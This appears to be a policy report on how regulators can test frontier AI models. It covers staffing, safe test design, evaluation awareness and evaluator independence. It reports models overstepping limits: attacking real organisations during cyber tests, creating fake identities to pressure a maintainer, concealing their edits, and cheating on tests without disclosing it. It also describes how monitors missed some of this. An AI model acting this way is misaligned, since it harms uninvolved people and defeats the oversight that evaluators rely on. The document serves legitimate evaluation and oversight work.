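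The annual cost in the next table also rests on assumptions. It uses British pay and an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 48 people at £150,000 each, including pension, taxes and office costs | £7.2 million |
| Model usage | 30 billion tokens for each of 18 models, nine-tenths of them input, at the current price of Mythos | £4.5 million |
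| Servers and simulated networks | A round figure | £2 million |
| Outside specialists and laboratory work | A round figure | £2 million |
| Total | | £15.7 million |

If developers provide the usage free, as requested above, the total falls to about £11 million. The authority should still budget for usage, because otherwise a developer can shorten a test by offering a smaller free allowance. Models with published weights are a separate expense, because the authority has to run them on its own or rented computers. AISI's access to public supercomputers is a large advantage for running these models.

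On these figures, the US centre's $10 million (about £7.5 million) is too little to fully test 18 models a year, while the roughly $27 million the administration requested would be enough. AISI's budget is more than four times the estimate, but it also covers research on how to make models safer and how society can adapt to them.

### Ways to fill the gaps

Permanent hiring gives an authority the most control but is the slowest option. Companies compete for anyone with experience, and two contributors to Ziosi's report on California's law have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. An authority that cannot match company salaries can still offer early access to several companies' models and the freedom to publish, both of which AISI mentions in its job adverts.

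Secondment brings in people who already have rare knowledge. An intelligence agency can lend staff with security clearance, and a developer can lend an engineer who knows how its models are trained. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, so even AISI would benefit from that knowledge. AISI describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged", though this may refer more to safeguards than to training. When the engineer returns, however, the developer may learn how the authority tests its models. The authority should have engineers seconded from developers build tools and explain results, but not let them see the questions in the final test.

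Martino Lena mentions Hungary's idea of placing EU safety teams inside the AI companies. The EU would first have to find people for those teams, so the idea would not fill a staffing gap.

Contractors can start within weeks and suit work that comes in bursts. But Christoph calls the pool of qualified independent evaluators even smaller than the AI Office's staff, and many of them also work for developers. The authority also loses the contractors' expertise when the contract ends, unless the contract gives it the test code and requires them to train its staff.

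A reserve would suit the peaks better. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, published by a Washington think tank, Rosen and O'Brien recommend a corps of experts with security clearance whom the US government could call up in an emergency. In the estimate above, nine reservists would cover the difference between the average and the peak. They would have to practise with the authority's software every few months to avoid spending the first of their three weeks learning it.

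The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts is the start of a reserve, because the AI Office can appoint some of them to evaluate a model. If each expert gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, the equivalent of three full-time testers. The experts would be most useful for checking whether a model's dangerous answer would work in practice, which takes rare expertise but few days.

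Countries can also share the testing. Three countries with separate teams of 25 would employ 75 people to test mostly the same models, and each developer would have to support three evaluations at once. A joint team, or an agreement to divide the risk areas among the countries, would cost far less. Britain, the US, the EU, Japan and South Korea already work on common methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Christoph.

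Sharing has two serious risks. A mistake in the joint test misleads every member at once, and one member's government can interrupt the supply of results. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and the White House held up AISI's access in September. Each country should therefore keep a few people who can repeat the most important tests. The cheapest safeguard is to exchange test software as well as conclusions, so that a partner can continue testing alone.

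AI models can write test code, generate thousands of prompts and sort the answers as dangerous or harmless. Sorting is where they save the most labour, but also where errors are hardest to notice. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts and the AI that sorts the answers misses one dangerous answer in five. The chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts falls from 87% to 80%. That loss is tolerable if specialists check a sample of the answers marked harmless. It would be much worse if the sorting model consistently missed one kind of danger, because more attempts would not help. The authority should also avoid using a developer's model to grade that developer's next one, since the two may make the same mistakes.

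### Banking supervisors and the case for a single institute

The staffing estimate also helps to decide whether every regulator should have its own testers. Banking supervisors have one of the stronger cases for having them. A general institute tests attacks on an ordinary company network, while banks run old mainframes and payment systems with fixed daily deadlines, and connect directly to other banks. Supervisors already employ people who know these systems.

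An institute also has its own priorities. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation of people. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so a supervisor outside that group has to rely on what AISI publishes.

The argument for a single institute is that separate regulators would mostly repeat the same work. A bank supervisor and an energy regulator both need to know how well a model can attack networks, and neither learns more by measuring it separately. If Britain's regulators for banking, energy, water, telecoms and aviation each had 25 testers, they would need 125 in total. AISI has taken about three years to build a technical staff of a little over 100. A developer with a launch date would also be unlikely to support five evaluations in the same month.

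The single institute is the better choice for testing models, provided each supervisor keeps a few specialists of its own. Four specialists would cost about £600,000 a year on the assumptions above, or 4% of the cost of a full evaluating body. They would decide what to ask the institute, interpret the answers for banks, and test banks' defences with models that anyone can buy.

The supervisor could also pay the institute to run a finance test, so that the institute doesn't always put the security agencies' questions first. Testing the six most important models each year, with three people spending three weeks on each, would take 54 person-weeks, or less than one and a half full-time testers. They could measure, for example, how quickly a model turns a new patch into an attack on banking software, which the ECB needs to know to judge banks' patching plans.

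The June executive order gave a similar role to the US Treasury, which is a finance ministry, not itself a bank supervisor. The Treasury can influence what the classified cyber tests measure, while the NSA and CISA supply most of the technical skill. Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues at the think tank consider it a weakness that independent evaluators appear to have no role in this process, and they doubt that government testers can keep up on their own.

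The ECB has a harder choice because the EU has no equivalent of AISI. The AI Office's safety unit would have to divide its time between questions about payment systems and enforcement cases. The ECB could lend the unit two or three specialists, which would add to the unit's capacity and give the ECB people who understand the results. A full testing team at the ECB would be useful mainly if the AI Office or ENISA lost access to a model, but a developer or government that refused them would probably refuse the ECB as well.

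## Running the tests safely and reading the results

Once a team has the model, the staff and the time, it still has to run tests that answer the authority's question without harming anyone. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because AISI published the tasks, the number of attempts and the limits of the tests along with the scores.

### One evaluation from start to finish

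The evaluators first write down the specific risk they want to test for. For example, they might ask whether the model could take over a company's network without human help once it has a foothold inside. From that question, the team knows what to build and what would count as success, whereas "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test.

The authority should then set a threshold, meaning the result that would change its decision, before anyone sees a score. It might decide, for example, that one complete takeover in ten attempts is enough to ask for stronger safeguards. If it waits for the results, people can dismiss three successes in ten as a fluke or treat them as proof, depending on whether they want the model released. AISI published no threshold with its Mythos results. That matters less for an institute that cannot block a release than it would for a regulator, whose decision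 the developer may challenge in court.

AISI used two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each challenge tests a specific skill and is fairly easy to repeat. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, with about five runs and up to 50 million tokens per run. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to chain many steps together, such as the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". An evaluation needs both kinds, since a model could manage every step separately and still fail to carry out a long attack.

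The test environment should let the model do everything being tested and nothing else. Evaluators then need to elicit the model's capabilities. AISI, for example, explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the simulated network and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges.

For the long attack, AISI recorded how many attempts succeeded completely and how many steps each attempt completed. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged only about 18, little more than the older model's average. About four-fifths of its lead came from the three complete runs. An official who saw only the averages would have taken the difference for a steady improvement.

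Evaluators then have to read the transcript of each run, because a scoring program that checks only for the right flag gives full marks to a model that found the flag by a shortcut. Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated, but most did not disclose it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Evaluators should also read the transcripts of failed runs, because a model that fails only because the task is broken will look harmless.

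Finally, the evaluators state what the result supports and how sure they are. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could "at least" attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It said "at least" because it expected a larger token budget to improve the scores. It also explained that its test ranges were easier than real networks because they had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result therefore justifies warning organisations with weak defences, but a supervisor can't use it to tell a well-defended bank whether it is safe.

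### How a test can harm people outside it

Evaluators switch off a model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and tell it to break into something. If the model can reach the internet, the exercise can become a real attack, launched from the evaluator's computers.

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on an old cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

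In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

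AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had not told them to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since models also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

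AISI noticed the unauthorised actions on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The actions had begun on 25 July, so a model without safeguards may have been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone knew.

The incident also reduced the value of the tests. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. Because these attempts were not independent, the usual calculations for repeated attempts do not apply to them.

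Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. One outside partner had built the tests involved in all four incidents. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's later analysis (2026).

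Some of these attacks succeeded. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case. The company later extended the search to about 481 million.

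Other developers had similar failures. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists, alongside its own case, a Meta model that hacked another company during testing. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), breached the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. After so many cases in one summer, a supervisory body should assume that its own tests could lead to similar incidents.

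### The controls that followed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. In the meantime, it added monitoring of tests while they run, changed how it designs tests and their environments, and tightened internet access. Such access now needs a specific justification. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as a first phase. Anthropic has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and mentions further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

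Both organisations accept that instructions to the model are not enough. AISI (2026) said in October that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), takes the same position and advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and connections, to give it few permissions and short-lived passwords, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. A supervisor that hires a contractor should ask to see the record of the last rehearsal.

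The July incidents exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught its own cases. The type that reviews a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A simple rule about which outside computers a model may contact has the further advantage that nothing the model writes can change it.

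Tighter controls probably make some results harder to interpret. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so a model's failure inside a sealed range is slightly weaker evidence than a failure with open access. Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. AISI is trying to keep its ranges realistic while restricting them, but it will have to show how much the restrictions reduce realism in each new range.

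Evaluators can study how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, without using real systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so that no action has any effect outside it. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and again created fake identities, but no real maintainer was involved. An exploit that works on a simulated server may still fail on a real one, so capability tests still need real software in a sealed network.

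### What can make a clean result misleading

The most basic problem is weak elicitation, such as a small token allowance or active filters. Evaluators can plot the score against the token budget to see whether they stopped too early. If the curve has levelled off, a larger budget would probably not have helped. If it is still rising, as it was for Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A curve can also level off because a tool is missing or a prompt is faulty, so evaluators also need to confirm that each task has a solution. AISI is adding such checks after mistakes in its July prompts.

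**Public test questions** can distort results in either direction. Developers train models on much of the internet, so a model may have seen the questions and even the answers. In a capability test, this raises the score and leads the evaluator to overestimate the danger, which is the safer mistake. In a test of refusals or good behaviour, it makes the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to handle only those questions.

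Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could study it, and added tests for the same behaviour to its pre-release checks. Both steps are sensible, but future models may be trained on accounts of the incident, and good behaviour in a similar test will then be weaker evidence. Evaluators respond by writing new questions and keeping some private. They can also compare scores on the public and private sets. The comparison works if the sets are equally difficult, which is hard to arrange when a single cyber range can take months to build.

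A later change to the model can make a correct result out of date. AISI's April finding on "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, held for only about a month before a newer checkpoint completed the range (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone who relies on a result should therefore know its date and model version, and ask the developer what has changed since.

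### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could pass every test and still cause harm in use. A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it cannot fake a success in the same way, because recognising a test does not help it break into a network that is beyond its skills. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could complete "The Last Ones" therefore holds whether or not the model suspected it was being tested.

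When a model notices that it is being tested, the problem is most serious in alignment tests, which check whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits when it has a chance to break them. Noticing a test does not always change the model's behavior, since it can raise the possibility, dismiss it and carry on as usual.

In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimates how often the model's awareness of a test affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines these figures. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of them, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

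As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose 100 audit transcripts contain one harmful action, and this awareness shaped a choice in 43 of the others. If the model would have done harm in all 43 had it believed the situation was real, the true rate is 44%. If awareness affected only trivial choices, the rate is still 1%. An official can do very little with a range that wide, and counting more precisely how often the model noticed the test would not narrow it.

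In the summer's incidents, reasoning about being in a test coincided with worse behaviour. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic at first took this reasoning at face value and said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers restarted the model partway through the PyPI attack and gave it stronger hints that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

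AISI's researchers found much the same when they recreated their own incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Regulators should do the same, because a developer has an interest in dismissing an alarming result on the grounds that the model had identified the test.

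Evaluators have several ways to deal with evaluation awareness, but none is sufficient. For example, they can make a test look more like ordinary work by including realistic files, tools and interruptions. The rise from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2 suggests this is getting harder with the newest models.

They can also change the clues and run the scenario again. This is the most informative method, because it measures the effect of awareness directly. With Opus 4.7, adding signs that nobody had authorised the attack greatly reduced how often the model went ahead. But the method depends on the model believing the altered clues. Anthropic had this problem when it tested newer models in a replica of the PyPI scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused harm less often than Mythos 5 had, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic was cautious about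 applying the result to the real world.

Reading the model's reasoning takes less work and is still useful when a model openly states a bad intention, but it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually reveal what the written reasoning leaves out, but in Anthropic's investigation they provided only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

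Anthropic's pre-release checks did not show that Mythos 5 was capable of behaviour this serious, even though the company had full access to the model and far more staff than any regulator. A clean result from an outside team with a few weeks to test alignment is even weaker evidence. An authority should treat it as one reason among several for allowing a release, and ask which safeguards would limit the damage if the result were wrong.

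### A checklist for officials

A non-specialist official can judge most evaluations by asking the evaluator for written answers to the questions below. The official can also ask whether the evaluator followed the first joint guidance from a network of government institutes, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July.

An authority can act on an alarming result if the evaluator can identify the version tested and a person has confirmed that the model did what the score indicates. To rely on a reassuring result, the authority needs satisfactory answers to nearly all the questions. Without them, the official should record that the test found no danger, not that the model is safe.

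| Question | Answer that supports relying on a clean result | AISI's April test of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What did the test ask? | The question on which the decision depends | Whether the model could carry out long attacks on its own |
| What was the threshold, and when did the authority set it? | A written threshold from before the first score | None published |
| Which version did the team test, and has it changed since? | The version due for release, with no later changes or with repeat tests | An early checkpoint; a newer one did better within weeks |
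| Could safeguards have caused the failures? | No, because the team also tested without them | Less important, since the main result was a success |
| How many attempts did the model get? | Enough to rule out the success rate that would be worrying | 10 on "The Last Ones"; about 5 per expert-level challenge |
| Was the score still rising when the budget ran out? | No | Yes, so the score is a minimum |
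| How did the test differ from real conditions? | A list of differences, with the likely effect of each | No defenders and no penalty for alarms, which made it easier |
| Did people read both successes and failures? | Yes, and they looked for cheating and broken tasks | AISI explained where the model got stuck on "Cooling Tower" |
| Could the model have seen the tasks in training? | No, or private tasks gave a similar result | A paper describes "The Last Ones" in detail |
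| Did the model recognise the test, and did that change its behaviour? | The team varied the clues and measured the difference | Less important, since a model cannot fake a success |
| Could the test have affected outsiders? | No, and somebody monitored it while it ran | Not described |
| What can the evaluator not conclude? | A plain statement that covers the case at hand | Whether the model could attack well-defended systems |

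## Reporting findings and staying independent of the developer

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, give them most of their information and read their report before anyone else does. METR, a US non-profit, relied heavily on Anthropic's own figures in its short assessment of Mythos 5.1. It also carried out a much larger study inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In that study it saw figures that contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in public, but it had to leave most of its best evidence out of the report.

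### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If models help build their successors, evaluators have less time to test each one before the next arrives. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, three times what the staffing estimate above allowed for one risk area of one model. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it also learned when most employees had gained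 access to each model, including unreleased ones. An outsider who relies on launch dates can't tell that a model has already been helping with research for months. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR gave this little weight because researchers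 who prepare experiments faster may still have to wait for the same training runs.

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, a claim that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

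Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. They could not have learned this from METR's headline figure either. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, so on a simple reading AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, still below two. The criticism of the August report depended on seeing the private version.

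Deeper access therefore changed what METR could say. In May, METR (2026) had found that the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In November, METR could compare the company's public wording with its own numbers.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can follow the benchmark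 argument, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, but they cannot see the redacted evidence that helped most of the team settle on about two. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is credible, since a competitor would want to know which uses of AI save the most research time. METR still published its criticism of the August report, so the redactions also didn't protect the company from embarrassment. But outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence supported a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3.

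METR's other reports have had much less removed. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from cases noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato said the same of its 2025 report on GPT-5, which left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. The Anthropic study probably had more removed because it was about how to do AI research faster.

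### Where a developer can influence the result

The terms in the last column are proposals for an authority that commissions an evaluation. Some go further than anything METR has obtained.

| Developer's opportunity | METR's study of Anthropic | Term that limits the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Anthropic chose to work with METR | The authority appoints the evaluator, or approves the developer's choice after seeing its contracts and personal ties |
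| Paying for the work | No fee, but free tokens | The authority pays a sum fixed in advance, whatever the result; the evaluator holds no shares in the developer |
| Supplying the model and the facts | Anthropic could decline individual requests | The evaluator chooses whom to interview and lists every refused request in its report |
| Reviewing the draft | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR controlled the conclusions | The developer has ten business days, gives a reason for each redaction and cannot change conclusions; the authority receives the full text |
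| Deciding on access next time | Anthropic's decision | Access lasts for several years, and the developer can end it early only for a stated cause, such as a security breach |

Personal ties are the hardest of these to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

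METR's reviews of May and November are good evidence that it can publish unwelcome findings, but they don't answer the objection about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year also has a reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody asks it to.

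Financial dependence is easier to deal with. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies also give it access and tokens for its research. Tokens don't pay salaries, but losing them would still set back an evaluator that relies on them for much of its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A consultancy should disclose what it earns from a developer and from advising clients on that developer's products, since either amount could exceed any fee for an evaluation.

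Operational independence is hard to combine with deep access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. People who can search for documents themselves depend less on what the company chooses to show them, but after some months in the same office they may start to share its assumptions. METR's secrecy rules make this harder to correct. METR (2026) limits the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames even for the developer, so few colleagues can question their work. An authority could require the evaluator to have at least one cleared reviewer who never works at the developer.

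Developers can also choose which facts to supply, for example by showing evaluators only their best test runs. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same version of a model makes this harder, because others can repeat the tests.

A developer's right to review an evaluator's draft varies a great deal, even between agreements involving the same two parties. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes to wording and method. According to 春夏冬's headline, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the new arrangement. This is an improvement even if Anthropic never used the old veto, because readers can't tell whether a developer with a veto has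 blocked other reviews.

### What the public bodies publish

AISI publishes the most about individual models, including an April report on Mythos Preview and an account of the July incident. But it shares some research only with certain agencies and companies, and outsiders can't tell how much that research would change their view of a model.

The US centre, CAISI, publishes much less. The federal framework is also secret, so a foreign regulator can learn that American officials tested a model but not what they tested it for.

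The EU AI Office has enforced the rules for only a few months and does not appear to have published a model evaluation. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the office to keep developers' trade secrets and source code confidential, but does not stop it from publishing its own conclusions.

| Body | What it makes public | What it keeps to a smaller circle |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Scores, attempts and limits for selected models; its own incident report | Much of its research |
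| CAISSI | Its agreements, its tasks and the total number of evaluations | Most results for unreleased models; all classified work |
| EU AI Office | Guidelines and procedures | Developers' documents and their answers to its requests |

These bodies also draw on the same small group of experts. METR works with AISI, belongs to a consortium run by CAISSI's parent agency, and gives the AI Office technical help. If a regulator asks METR for a second opinion on a model that METR has already assessed for the developer, it may get the same opinion the developer did.

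### Full publication or confidential reporting

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the most developed case for publishing evidence as well as conclusions. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so scientists need to see the evidence and draw their own conclusions. Competing companies rarely share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Publication also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators only have to announce a verdict, a developer can hire a lenient evaluator and few people will notice.

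Cotra accepts that some things must stay private. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had hacked the platform Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as METR can. Readers of the Anthropic study cannot interpret its findings as well as the people who wrote it.

The case for confidentiality depends on who could use the information. An evaluator should never publish a working recipe for a weapon. It can publish a way around a model's safeguards once the developer has fixed the weakness, as security researchers do with software flaws. Commercial secrets are a harder case. A description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and people who think AI is advancing too fast should count that as a harm to safety. But Anthropic also benefits from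 the secrecy, so it should not decide alone what to remove.

Having someone else read METR's full report would help more than arguing over each redaction. The AI Office, or an evaluator that Anthropic did not choose, could read it and state publicly whether the evidence supports an estimate of about two. The secrets would stay private, and the public would have a second judgement to rely on. Redactions could also expire, since new models arrive so quickly that a benchmark score for an unreleased one will probably have little commercial value after a year.

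Authorities should not rely only on reports sent to them in confidence. An authority with the full text can act on it, but nobody else can tell if it does nothing. It should at least publish the question, the model version, the conclusion with its range, and the type of evidence withheld. The range belongs in the first sentence, because summaries tend to drop it. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" and omits both the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

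### After a serious finding

Suppose that eight days before a launch, evaluators find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in 18 of 20 attempts. They should tell the developer the same day, because only the developer can fix the safeguards, and tell any authority that has power over the release. If the same prompt might work on other models, their developers need to know too. Operators of hospitals or power grids need a warning mainly when the danger will remain after the launch. The contract must allow all these warnings, since a general confidentiality clause could otherwise block them, as the first Glasswing terms did for partners' findings.

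The developer then changes its filters, and the evaluators repeat the test. If the prompt now fails in all 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. The evaluators need many more attempts, and they should also try new wordings, because a filter may block only the original.

Developers have made such fixes on the advice of bodies that had no power to require them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had started testing the safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen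 reports of weaknesses, which led to further fixes.

A developer loses much more by delaying a launch than by adding a filter, and there seems to be no public case in which a safety institute's advice alone postponed a launch. The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 followed a request from the US government, which had just imposed export controls on a competitor. In the EU, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, but it has not publicly used that power. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents. Their models had attacked real systems, which gave them a much stronger incentive to slow down than a critical report would.

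METR's finding may have had some effect. On 10 November, five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, so METR may not have changed the company's mind. But a company preparing to sell shares has to be careful with a claim that an outside evaluator has just publicly disputed.

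An institute without legal powers can make its advice harder to ignore by agreeing on a procedure with the developer before testing starts. The developer could promise to answer any serious finding in writing within two business days, to allow a repeat test, and to state in its system card which findings remained open at launch. If the developer releases the model despite a warning, the institute can publish the date of the warning and how serious it considered the problem, without describing the attack. This is the only penalty the institute can impose, and the developer can block it if it has a veto over publication.
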